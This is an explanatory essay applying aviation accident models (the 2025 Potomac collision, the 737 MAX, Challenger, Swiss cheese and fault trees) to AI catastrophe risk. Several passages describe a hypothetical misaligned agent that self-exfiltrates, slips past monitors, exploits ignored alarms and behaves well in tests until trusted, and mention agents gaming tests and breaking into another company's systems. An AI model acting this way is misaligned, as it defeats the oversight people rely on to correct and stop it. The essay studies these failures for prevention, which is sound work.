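# Chain-of-events models of catastrophe: accident analysis from aviation applied to advanced AI

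## How investigators explain a plane crash, and what an AI catastrophe would be

An accident model is a general account of how accidents happen. Investigators use one to decide what to look for after an accident, and engineers use one to decide what to fix beforehand. The oldest and most familiar are chain-of-events models, which describe an accident as the end of a series of events and conditions that someone could have interrupted at several points. Aviation has relied on these models for decades. More recently, researchers and policymakers have proposed using them to think about how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. A 2025 collision near Washington is a good example of an accident that can be explained this way.

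### The collision over the Potomac

At about 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. The jet, American Airlines flight 5342 from Wichita, carried 64 people and the helicopter carried three. All 67 died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates civil aviation accidents, spent a year on the case. Its report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), reconstructs the accident in full and runs to nearly 400 pages.

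The jet was approaching runway 1, where more than nine in ten arrivals from the south landed, when the tower controller asked the crew to take runway 33 instead because he wanted more space between arrivals. The captain remarked that he didn't really want to, then agreed. The jet now had to leave the straight path and circle in across the river.

The helicopter was flying down the same river in the other direction, on a pilot's annual night-vision evaluation. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told its crew about a jet "circling" to runway 33, but they did not hear the word "circling" because of poor radio reception. The instructor pilot replied almost at once that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which meant keeping clear of it by eye. The controller approved. The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five airplanes approaching in the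 dark, and the NTSB concluded that the instructor had probably picked out the wrong light.

A conflict alert began in the tower 26 seconds before the collision. The controller asked whether the helicopter had the jet in sight, then told it to pass behind. One of the helicopter's pilots happened to press a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor again reported an aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation. Six seconds before the collision, he told the pilot to come left, which would have made sense if the jet had been among the airplanes to his right, but it was on his left. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before the two aircraft collided at roughly 278 feet, above the helicopter route's 200-foot ceiling.

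### Sorting the findings

The board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB press release, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). It grouped the main findings as probable cause, further causal factors and contributing factors. James Reason, a British psychologist whose 1997 book on organisational accidents the NTSB cites, offered terms for sorting them by when a weakness arose and how it caused harm. An *active failure* is an error or violation by people in direct contact with the system, and it takes effect immediately. A *latent condition* is a weakness that design, management or regulation created earlier and that does no harm until other events expose it. A *layer of defence* is anything meant to stop a hazard from causing a loss, such as a device, a procedure, a monitor or a regulator. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can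 lead to a loss if conditions are unfavourable. In this crash, the hazard was a helicopter and an airliner at nearly the same height on crossing paths.

Several active failures are easy to find. The instructor claimed to see an airplane he had not positively identified. The controller never told the jet's crew about the helicopter. When the alert came, he asked a question, although procedure required him to issue a safety alert with the other aircraft's position and an instruction to turn, climb or descend. His assistant was writing down helicopter movements when she should have been watching the sky.

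The helicopter's crew flew almost 80 feet above the ceiling, but their altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, so their altitude is harder to classify as a simple active failure. Permitted altimeter tolerances and the disturbed airflow around the helicopter can together produce an error that large, even in a helicopter that passes every check. The error would not matter at cruising height, but under a 200-foot ceiling, a crew could exceed the limit while believing they were obeying it. The Army had not made sure its pilots knew this. In radar data for the stretch of route where the collision happened, 260 of 523 helicopter flights over 13 months went above the limit at some point.

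That ceiling was part of the most serious latent condition. A helicopter flying exactly as recommended on the chart, at 200 feet over the eastern bank, would have passed about 75 feet beneath a jet on the correct glidepath to runway 33. The gap was smaller if the helicopter was farther from the bank or the jet was a little low. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control and drew the route, required a yearly review of such charts but could produce no record of having done one for Washington. Army pilots tended to assume that staying below the published altitude kept them clear of airliners, but the FAA had never designed the routes to do that.

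On most nights, pilots kept helicopters and airliners apart by looking out of the window. This practice, called visual separation, had become the ordinary way to move helicopters through busy airspace without delaying the airliners. One pilot told investigators that he sometimes answered a traffic call before he had found the traffic, if he knew it was far away. Controllers came to trust such replies, assuming that the pilot had seen the traffic. The NTSB called this drift "normalization of deviance". The phrase, from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, describes how a shortcut that repeatedly does no harm becomes normal practice.

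One tower controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, and the total reached 12 aircraft about 90 seconds before the collision. The supervisor had not split the job between two controllers, although enough staff were on duty to do so. Since June 2024, local rules had no longer required a written reason for combining the two positions. Airplanes and helicopters also used separate radio frequencies, so neither crew could hear what the other was telling the controller.

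Some defences were missing, and others could not work when they were needed. The jet's collision-avoidance system called out "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the impact. Its stronger alerts, which tell a crew to climb or descend, were suppressed below 900 feet during a descent because the designers wanted to spare crews a stream of needless commands near airports. In simulations of the accident, a newer system that could give such commands down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90 percent. The helicopter had no built-in traffic warning. Its pilots carried tablets whose software could have raised an alert 48 seconds before the collision, but their helmets could not receive the sound. The tower had a conflict alert, but such warnings become much less effective when they sound too often. Research that the NTSB cites found that 81 to 87 percent of these alerts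 were nuisance alarms, and on the recordings an alert is audible behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the crash.

The FAA had years of data that could have revealed all this. Between October 2021 and December 2024, commercial airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those encounters, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an accident but did not, because a defence held or by luck. Calling all 15,214 encounters near misses, as newspapers have tended to do, is too strong, because the radar counts do not show how many of those crews were watching each other as they should. By another measure the airport even looked fairly safe, with 13.9 collision-avoidance commands per 10,000 flights,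 against 21.7 nationally. Still, the 85 very close encounters are hard to dismiss, pilots and controllers had filed reports about the same conflicts, and the FAA did not act on warnings from its own tower staff. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the conditions for the tragedy were "in place long before the night" it happened.

Investigators also ruled out several possible causes. A bad solder joint had made the helicopter's transponder send the wrong identifying address, and wrong settings kept it from broadcasting its position by a newer satellite-based system. The NTSB found that neither defect contributed, since the tower's radar was tracking the helicopter anyway and the jet had no equipment to receive the missing broadcast. A fault counts as a cause only if things might have gone differently without it. The NTSB ruled out pilot fatigue, the weather and a shortage of tower staff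 for the same reason.

### Why the investigation does not look for someone to blame

The NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability, which courts and employers can address separately. One practical reason to separate these jobs is that people tend to blame whoever last handled the controls. In this case, that person's replacement would have flown the same route with the same altimeter, looking at the same row of lights. As in earlier cases, the board argued that urging pilots to look harder cannot overcome the limits of human eyesight.

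Blame also discourages people from reporting problems. Others can learn from a near miss only if the people involved admit to it, and they are often the ones who made the mistake. Reason described a "just culture", in which workers are encouraged to report hazards, including their own errors. The Army unit in this accident had very little reporting of any kind. None of the pilots investigators interviewed could recall filing a near-miss report, and one company's safety officer had filed only one report since taking the job, about a bird strike. The brigade's safety manager said such reports would have helped reveal the trouble around the airport.

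Investigators who aim to prevent accidents can also push to remove a plainly dangerous condition before they have a complete explanation. In March 2025, about five weeks after the collision, the NTSB urged the FAA to stop helicopters from using that part of the route while runway 33 was receiving arrivals. Three days later, the FAA removed the stretch from its charts. The NTSB did not settle on a probable cause until the following January.

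### Dominoes and Swiss cheese

In a CNN report, *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC*, Skores summed up the findings as "a chain of errors". The image goes back at least to Herbert William Heinrich, an American insurance engineer whose *Industrial Accident Prevention* first appeared in 1931. Heinrich pictured an accident as a row of five dominoes. The first stands for a worker's ancestry and social surroundings, the second for a personal fault such as recklessness, the third for an unsafe act or a mechanical hazard, the fourth for the accident, and the fifth for the injury. Each domino knocks over the next, so removing one stops the fall there, and Heinrich thought the third was the one to remove. He attributed 88 percent of industrial accidents to unsafe acts by people, a figure later researchers have had no good way to check.

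Parts of the Washington accident fit Heinrich's domino model. Because the word "circling" was lost, the instructor expected a jet on the straight approach, so he searched there and missed the one on his left. The older findings don't form such a chain. The people who drew the helicopter route did not cause the supervisor to combine two jobs, and the supervisor had nothing to do with the altimeter. These weaknesses had separate origins and existed together, some of them for years. An investigator who followed Heinrich strictly would focus on the instructor's unsafe act and recommend better instructors.

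In the 1990s, Reason developed a different picture, the *Swiss cheese model*, in which each layer of defence is a slice of cheese between a hazard and the people it could hurt. Every slice has holes, since no defence is perfect. A hole in one slice does no harm if another slice is solid at that spot. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up for a moment and let the hazard through. Active failures open some of the holes, usually briefly, and latent conditions create others that can stay open for years.

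The holes also move, and over Washington some of them opened and closed within minutes. The controller felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the crash, recovered when a helicopter left his airspace, and was probably overwhelmed again when the traffic built up. The hole in the jet's warning system opened whenever an airliner descended below 900 feet. Runway 33 took only 5 to 7 percent of arrivals from the south, so the crossing path was empty when most helicopters passed. The gap in the route design was always open. The years without a collision therefore gave little evidence that the route was safe, because one would expect the same record from bad holes that seldom lined up.

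The two models make different claims about causation. For Heinrich, causes form a sequence: A brings about B, and B brings about C. For Reason they form a conjunction. Write H for the presence of the hazard and F₁ to Fₙ for the failure of each of n defences. The loss occurs when

H and F₁ and F₂ and … and Fₙ

are all true at once. Each term is necessary, in that system on that day, and no term is sufficient. A latent condition need not push anything over. It leaves a way open, and something else comes through.

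Both men drew the same encouraging conclusion, that removing any one element would have prevented the accident. This is true but slightly misleading. Had the jet's captain followed his first inclination and declined runway 33, everyone on board would probably have landed safely, but the helicopter route would still have run beneath the approach, leaving later jets at risk. Preventing this one collision would have been much easier than preventing collisions of this kind, so Reason recommends fixing the holes that last. However, his model does not identify the holes or provide a way to find them before an accident. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to all chain models, including Reason's, because they reduce accidents to a series of failures.

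### What an AI catastrophe would be

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as code, files and networks. An agent with a login to a company's servers is more like an aircraft in busy airspace than a chatbot that answers one question is, because the agent's mistakes have consequences before anyone reads its output.

*Misalignment* is a difference between the goals an AI system acts on and those its developers or users intended. It can arise because developers train the system by rewarding some results over others, rather than writing out its goals, and the training may favour something close to but different from what they wanted. For example, if a developer rewards a programming agent whenever its code passes a set of tests, the agent may learn to alter the tests instead of writing good code.

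*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrict or stop AI systems whose actions cause harm. Pilots use the term differently, for an aircraft that departs from controlled flight. An *AI catastrophe* is harm from AI on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or worse. This threshold is deliberately high, so it excludes serious failures such as a false medical summary that injures a patient.

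The comparison with air crashes fits some kinds of AI harm better than others. An *accident* is an unintended event that causes a loss people wanted to prevent. Suppose an agent that manages a hospital's drug orders confuses two units of measurement, and neither the pharmacist nor the software check catches the error. The Swiss cheese model applies here with hardly any adjustment, because nobody wanted the result and the agent wasn't trying to get past the checks.

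Misuse is different because a person intends the harm, for instance by getting a model to help design a weapon. Someone blocked by one defence will try another. The layers of defence may resemble those against accidents, but they fail together partly because someone is looking for gaps in all of them. Aviation has the same problem with hijacking and sabotage, and handles it mainly as security, with passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors.

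Deliberate action by an AI system is hard to classify as either an accident or an attack. A misaligned agent might get around a monitor because the monitor stands between it and its goal. "Deliberate" here means only that the system selects an action for what the action will bring about, which need not involve consciousness or malice. To the developers, such an event would still be an accident, since none of them intended it, but to whoever designed the monitor it would look more like an attack. Aviation has few precedents. The nearest is the 2015 Germanwings crash, in which the co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The cockpit door had been strengthened against hijackers, and the co-pilot, who was inside and knew how it worked, used that defence to keep the captain out.

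### The proposal

In the chain-of-events model, an AI catastrophe, like a crash, would need several weaknesses to coincide, so people could prevent it at several points. For example, an AI company might run a misaligned agent on its own servers that would copy itself to outside computers if it got the chance. For serious harm to follow, the tests before its release would have to miss this tendency, and somebody, perhaps months earlier, would have to give the agent wider network access than its work required. The monitoring program would have to miss the copying, or staff used to false alarms would have to ignore the warning. Any attempt to shut the copies down would also have to fail or come too late. Most of these weaknesses have a counterpart in the accident over the Potomac. A company that fixed any one of them might avoid the disaster without ever learning that the agent was misaligned.

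If the chain-of-events model applies to AI, developers can make it reasonably safe without a perfect solution to misalignment. Imperfect tests, monitors and rules could together provide decent protection, as imperfect altimeters, controllers and pilots do on nearly every flight. This possibility is attractive because developers cannot yet guarantee the goals of the systems they build.

But the argument depends on conditions that hold in aviation and may not hold for AI. There must be several real defences, and a company in a hurry may have only one or two. Those defences must also have different holes. If the tests and the monitor share a blind spot, using both protects little better than using one. Finally, people need a chance to learn where the holes are. Commercial aviation learned this from accidents that killed dozens or hundreds of people and left everyone else free to study the wreckage,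 but a catastrophe on the scale defined above might leave no chance to investigate.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether misalignment is just one weakness among several. In the example it is, and the other layers work the same way whatever the agent's reason for trying to get out. Someone who expects far more capable systems will doubt that. Such a system, if misaligned, might study the monitor, notice which alarms the staff ignore, and behave well in every test until it was given wider access. Misalignment would then lead it to exploit the other weaknesses, and the number of layers would matter much less than whether any of them could stop an opponent that was searching them for flaws.

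## Latent conditions in airlines and in AI companies

In the example of an agent that copies itself to outside computers, most of the weaknesses existed before the agent acted. Reason thought safety work should concentrate on latent conditions like these, because people can find them before an accident. AI researchers have since proposed lists of latent conditions in AI companies. Judging those lists requires a strict definition of a latent condition and a way to tell whether an item meets it.

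### What counts as a latent condition

Reason at first wrote about latent "errors" and "failures". In *Good and bad reasons*, Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) trace the later term "latent conditions" to John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer who helped Reason sketch the first version of his model in 1987. Wreathall argued that a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake. A manager who buys the cheaper of two acceptable sensors has done nothing wrong, but may have created a latent condition.

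Before he developed the Swiss cheese model, Reason compared latent conditions to "resident pathogens", an image he drew from his two years at medical school. He proposed that a system with more pathogens is more likely to have an accident, and that people higher in an organisation can create more of them. He also thought that investigators could detect pathogens before an accident, whereas they usually discover active errors only afterwards.

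A latent condition can contribute to an accident by weakening a defence or by making an active failure more likely. Whether a mistake counts as an active failure or a latent condition depends partly on timing. A programmer who deletes a safety check during an emergency commits an active failure if the system crashes that afternoon, but the deletion becomes a latent condition if nobody notices it for a year.

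Latent conditions differ from a "root cause", which suggests one origin from which everything else followed. There are usually several latent conditions, and they may be unrelated. They also differ from background conditions such as gravity, which is necessary for an airplane to crash but which nobody could have removed.

The usual test is counterfactual. Call the accident A and the condition L. In the strict form, L contributed if A would not have happened without it, with everything that did not depend on L left as it was. Investigators can seldom be that certain about an old weakness, so they often settle for a weaker form, in which L contributed if it made the accident more likely:

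P(A if L is present) > P(A if L is removed)

Gravity passes both forms of the test, so the test is useful only for conditions that somebody could have changed. It also requires a definite alternative. "Without the single sensor" is clear if it means having two sensors and comparing them, but "without the bad culture" could mean almost anything. The strict form fails when either of two faults would have been enough on its own. If a company's monitor is switched off and also cannot read the relevant files, fixing only one fault changes nothing, so an investigator has to imagine fixing both.

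### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus launched a version of its A320 with more efficient engines, and airlines ordered it in large numbers. Boeing responded in 2011 with the 737 MAX, an update of an airliner that first flew in 1967. The MAX appealed to airlines largely because pilots who already flew the 737 would need little new training. Boeing agreed to take $1 million off the price of each aircraft it sold to Southwest Airlines if the pilots needed simulator sessions.

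The new engines were larger, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software to counter this, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the wing met the air. During development, Boeing extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not learn of that change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

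In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) attribute this to business pressure, which led Boeing to suppress many of the safety activities around the new software. They write that Boeing pointed regulators to the successful use of MCAS on a military tanker, the KC-46. But the MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots. For example, the tanker's version compared two sensors.

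Just after Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was far too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots pulled it up, more than 20 times, until the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar false reading, killing another 157 people. Regulators then grounded the fleet for well over a year.

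MCAS's reliance on a single sensor passes the strict test. If the software had compared both sensors and shut itself off when they disagreed, as it does now, neither crew would have had to counteract it. Boeing's silence about the software is a harder case. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same airplane. None of them had heard of MCAS, but with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they cut power to the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. A crew could therefore survive without the information, though having it would surely have improved the odds.

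Telling pilots about the danger of MCAS was a much weaker remedy than removing the danger. By the time of the Ethiopian flight, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and how to disable it. The pilots cut the power, but at that speed they could not move the tail by hand, and the flight data suggest that they switched the power back on.

Commercial pressure is the oldest of these conditions and the hardest to test. Boeing also competed with Airbus when it designed the 777, which has a good safety record, so competition alone does not explain much. The discount Boeing promised Southwest is a better candidate explanation, because it gave Boeing a specific reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

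### *Challenger* and the normalization of deviance

Kroll and colleagues argue that before a disaster, somebody usually knew about the danger and the organisation failed to act. The standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-ring seals in a joint of one booster rocket had stiffened in the cold and let hot gas escape.

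Diane Vaughan concluded in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the popular explanation that they knowingly broke them under pressure to keep to the schedule. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings at all. When engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they studied it, decided that the seal had enough margin, and accepted the risk through the proper procedure. Later flights brought more damage, and each time the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted. By 1985, damage that would have alarmed them four years earlier seemed normal to them.

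This was the original case of the *normalization of deviance* that the NTSB later saw over Washington. Each successful flight loosened the limit on acceptable damage and made people more confident in the looser limit. The people involved in such a process see a growing body of experience, even if it might look reckless to an outsider.

The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their data, which were incomplete, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. Kroll and colleagues conclude that people who object need protection and some real power over the decision, as well as permission to speak. They think an organisation should agree in advance which concerns will stop a launch, so that nobody has to win the same argument before each one.

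### What researchers have proposed for AI companies

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives an early account of latent conditions at AI developers, which it calls "organizational risks". It argues that serious accidents would happen even if developers had no rivals and nobody misused their systems. Nuclear accidents happen even though engineers have a well-tested theory of how reactors work, and AI developers have no comparable theory of the systems they build.

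Some of the weaknesses they describe could exist in any company, such as executives who treat safety as a formality or employees who fear retaliation for speaking up. Others are particular to AI. They say many researchers cannot tell whether their work makes a system safer or merely more capable. For example, developers train models on users' preferences partly to reduce toxic language, and may count the result as a safety improvement. But users also prefer cleverer answers, so the same training can make a model more capable and therefore more dangerous. They call it "safetywashing" when a company exaggerates its commitment to safety, including when it advertises this kind of improvement as safety work. Their remedies include a chief risk officer, an audit team that reports directly to the board, and a rule that at least 30 percent of research scientists work on safety.

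A small but real AI accident happened at OpenAI, where researchers tidying some code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward they were using to train a model. The training then favoured the responses they meant to discourage, and by morning the model was producing hateful and sexually explicit text. The reversed sign was an active failure, and the latent condition was that nothing was in place to stop a training run that went wrong overnight.

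Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside also invent a story about a company whose chief risk officer warns that its next model could help hackers. The other executives outvote him. A novice then uses the model to get surprisingly far into a bank's network before failing, and the company patches that one weakness. When the officer asks for a delay before releasing a second model, the chief executive replies that things turned out fine last time. The executives take the failed break-in as evidence that their defences work, much as NASA was reassured when damaged O-rings held. Terrorists later use the second model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The story illustrates how normalization could work in an AI company, but because it is fiction, it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

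Three years later, Kroll and colleagues drew up a longer list of six "unlearned lessons", each with past disasters and a counterpart in AI. Their title alludes to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the 1965 book in which Ralph Nader objected that carmakers blamed crashes on drivers and roads while ignoring the design of the cars. The "AUC" in the title is a common measure of a model's accuracy. Kroll and colleagues think AI developers make a similar mistake when they treat a model's test scores as a measure of safety.

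| Unlearned lesson | Disaster | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | *Challenger*; the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, where knowledge of the maintenance work was scattered | Developers treat good benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers cannot veto a launch |
| Permanent rush | Chernobyl; the submarine USS *Scorpion*, lost after the Navy shortened its overhaul | Companies invoke an "AI race" and ship test versions that others come to depend on |
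| No bad news | The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank | Companies sideline research on harms or send it through lawyers and publicists |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Developers rely on filters and guard models instead of managing the whole system |
| Kicking the can | A fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car; Air France flight 447 | A nurse takes the blame for missing a chatbot's dangerous advice about medicines |

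The bank is perhaps the most instructive of these. Its risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would badly damage the bank's bond holdings. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and set off the run that destroyed it. An AI company would repeat this mistake if its model failed a test for dangerous capabilities and the company then decided the test was too strict.

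The last lesson is that a company may rely on people as a defence without giving them the means to prevent an accident. When Uber's car failed to recognise a person with a bicycle, prosecutors charged the safety driver, even though researchers have known since at least the 1980s that people who only supervise automation tend to lose concentration. Kroll and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position, who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. A company that counts "human review" as a layer of defence may be relying on, for example, a nurse who has too little time and no way to check the AI's advice.

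The evidence for the six lessons is uneven. The Boeing and bank cases are specific, but several of the AI examples describe the industry in general without naming a company or an accident. Kroll and colleagues do cite studies in which people who work on responsible AI report that incentives and company structures hinder their work. Such reports are good evidence that these conditions exist, but weaker evidence that they cause accidents.

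### The dispute over risk "from AI"

Kroll and colleagues also criticise people who worry that AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. They think this group treats AI as so alien that existing safety knowledge does not apply, and therefore looks only for technical solutions such as better alignment. They "reject questions of risk 'from AI,' as a disaster in itself". In their view, risk arises when an organisation uses a model among particular people, rules and incentives, and speculation about future inventions distracts from this.

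Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside wrote their overview too early to be answering these critics, but it suggests a reply. They recommend the Swiss cheese model and draw on research into organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, but they argue that this safety science leaves something out. While misuse, competition and careless organisations come with many dangerous technologies, they regard systems that pursue goals against human interests as a risk unique to AI.

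Both groups discuss a program that American healthcare providers used to decide which patients needed extra care. It estimated medical need from past spending. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. Kroll and colleagues classify this as poor risk perception, because the developers worried about bias but did not see that their measure would introduce it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside present it as a system succeeding at a measurable stand-in while missing the real goal, and they fear that more capable systems will do this in ways that are harder to correct. Both descriptions are accurate. A better review could have caught the problem with spending, which supports Kroll and colleagues' reading, but Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside are worried about goals that no reviewer would recognise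 in time.

Kroll and colleagues are right that a model with excellent alignment scores can do great harm in a badly run company. Their dismissal of hypothetical systems is less convincing, partly because it is hard to reconcile with their own advice. They recommend "premortems", in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and works out why, and they want companies to employ people who dwell on the worst case. It is hard to do either without thinking about things that have not happened yet. Some of what they call speculative has also begun to happen. In July 2026, the month their paper appeared, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems.

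### Why finding a latent condition proves little

Every organisation has latent conditions, so an investigator who looks for them after an accident will find some. Reason made this point himself, according to *James Reason's Swiss Cheese Model*, a textbook chapter on his work. Finding latent conditions is therefore weak evidence that they caused the accident.

Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004), in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, complain that investigators had come to look for latent conditions whether or not the facts called for it. Their main example is a Boeing 747 that ran off the end of a wet runway in Bangkok in September 1999, without serious injuries. Just before touchdown, the captain told the first officer to abandon the landing and climb away. About four seconds later, the captain pulled back the thrust levers without saying anything. The Australian investigators, who used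 Reason's model, criticised the airline's procedures and training for waterlogged runways. Young and colleagues think the investigators should have tried harder to explain why an experienced captain did something so contrary to his training. They suggest that stress, tiredness or panic may have played a part.

They go too far when they conclude that the captain's act made the airline's failings irrelevant. Better preparation for standing water might have kept the airplane on the runway even after his mistake, in which case both would count as causes. (One of the four authors had been manager of flight safety at Qantas, the airline involved.) But they are right that a faulty manual is easy to find in any airline and looks sinister only after an accident.

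Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. After a crash, an investigator works backwards from the damage and picks out the memo that predicted it. The person who received the memo may have had fifty others, most about problems that never led to an accident. Young and colleagues recommend working forwards instead, reconstructing what people knew at each point before considering the outcome. An investigator can also ask how many similar warnings the organisation received and what became of them.

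It is also hard to decide how far back to trace the causes. MCAS depended on one sensor partly because Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false command and correct it within seconds. That assumption helped Boeing avoid new pilot training, which it wanted to do because it was competing with Airbus, whose new engines were attractive when fuel was expensive. At some point, going further back stops being useful, but the evidence does not settle where. Federal prosecutors, who settled a fraud charge with Boeing in 2021, concentrated on two technical pilots who had misled the FAA. A congressional committee went further, examining Boeing's management and the practice of letting Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf.

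A sensible rule is to stop tracing causes at the last condition that the audience could change. The same fact may then be a latent condition for one reader and background for another. Boeing's managers could not end competition with Airbus, but they could have refused to offer the training discount, and a legislature could forbid such discounts.

Reason came to share some of these doubts. Larouzee and Le Coze note that in 1997 he wrote that the pendulum "may have swung too far" towards causes distant in time and place. Young and colleagues report that he went further in two conference talks in 2003. He said that remote factors are mostly beyond the control of the people who run a system, and that a more exhaustive inquiry will find more of them. They also exist in many systems and do not distinguish those about to have an accident from those running normally. Yet he had written in 1997 that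 removing latent conditions in advance was still the best way to make a system safer. The two positions are compatible, because a latent condition can be worth fixing even if it played no part in a particular accident.

Explanations of the 1986 Chernobyl explosion depend heavily on what the investigator expects to find. Young and colleagues attribute it mainly to a series of active errors by operators who disconnected the safety systems. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside blame a badly prepared night shift and cite the disaster as proof that catastrophes can happen without competitive pressure. Kroll and colleagues describe intense pressure. The government wanted reactors built quickly, and the fatal test ran late into the night because nearby factories needed electricity to meet their quotas. They also say that the operators insisted they had followed procedure. Some of this is a disagreement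 about facts, but much of it comes from the choice of model, which, according to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, shapes the analysis and therefore the results. The review *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* reports that accidents in different industries have similar causes. The similarity may be real, or it may partly reflect investigators looking for the same things.

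### What would show that a condition matters

The obvious remedy is to compare organisations that had accidents with similar ones that did not. Suppose that a serious accident happens at an AI company that rushes its releases. How much the rush tells us depends on how common it is elsewhere:

odds of an accident, given rush = overall odds × P(rush, given an accident) / P(rush, given no accident)

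If 95 percent of the companies without accidents also rush, the fraction cannot exceed 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so learning that a company rushes should raise its estimated odds of an accident by at most about 5 percent. If only 10 percent of the companies without accidents rush, learning this could raise the estimated odds up to tenfold. Neither Kroll and colleagues nor Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside make such a comparison.

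A condition shared by safe and unsafe companies may still be an important cause of accidents. If no car had seat belts, researchers could not learn their value by comparing fatal crashes with harmless ones, but fitting them would save many lives. If every leading AI company is in a hurry, rush may be a cause of this kind. Reason's complaint that remote factors are present everywhere is therefore a stronger argument against using them to explain one accident, or to predict the next, than against removing them.

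Researchers can learn the effect of a condition that everyone shares only if someone changes it. A few companies, or a few teams within one company, could allow more time for safety review while others kept to their usual schedule. Because serious accidents are rare, researchers would have to count something more frequent, such as dangerous behaviour that reviewers missed. They could create test cases themselves, much as in the "chaos engineering" that Kroll and colleagues describe, where software operators deliberately cause failures in a working system to see whether it recovers. An AI company could have a test agent attempt a forbidden but harmless action, then compare how often hurried and unhurried reviewers notice.

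An experiment like this tests only whether rush weakens one defence, not whether it leads to catastrophe. But if hurried reviewers missed twice as many planted faults, this would show that "permanent rush" weakens the company's review process, without anyone having to wait for an accident.

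## How likely it is that every defence fails together

An accident investigator knows that every defence failed, because the accident happened, and has to find out how. A forecaster has to estimate how often all the defences will fail together in future, which requires a probability for each failure and an account of how one failure affects the next.

An estimate also has to cover more than one path to an accident. Before January 2025, the exact sequence that led to the collision over the Potomac, down to the 0.8 seconds in which a pilot pressed a switch, was extremely unlikely. Some collision between a helicopter and an airliner near that airport was far more likely, judging by the 85 very close encounters on record, because it could happen in many other ways. A forecaster who takes the chain of events from an accident report and multiplies the probabilities will greatly underestimate the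 risk of that kind of accident.

### Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties

A *fault tree* is a standard engineering diagram that works backwards from a loss. The analyst writes the loss at the top, lists beneath it what would have to be true for it to happen, and then does the same for each of those conditions. An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold, and an OR gate joins conditions when any one of them is enough. Reason's Swiss cheese model is, in effect, a fault tree with a single AND gate.

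Take the agent that copies itself to outside computers. The top event is a copy running where the company cannot reach it. For that, the agent must attempt the copying, it must have enough network access, and nobody must stop it in time, so these three go under an AND gate. The last of them has branches of its own. Either the monitoring program misses the copying or the staff ignore the alarm, and since one is enough, they go under an OR gate. Suppose the monitor misses one attempt in ten and the staff ignore one alarm in ten. The chance that nobody intervenes is then

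1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19, or 19 percent

The monitor and the staff form a single layer, which fails if either one does, because an alarm is useful only if the monitor raises it and somebody responds. A company that counted them as two layers would multiply one tenth by one tenth and wrongly put the chance of failure at 1 percent.

The analyst can use the finished tree to list the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event. Sets with the fewest failures deserve attention first. On the 737 MAX as Boeing first sold it, one faulty sensor and a crew that could not recover were enough to lose the aircraft.

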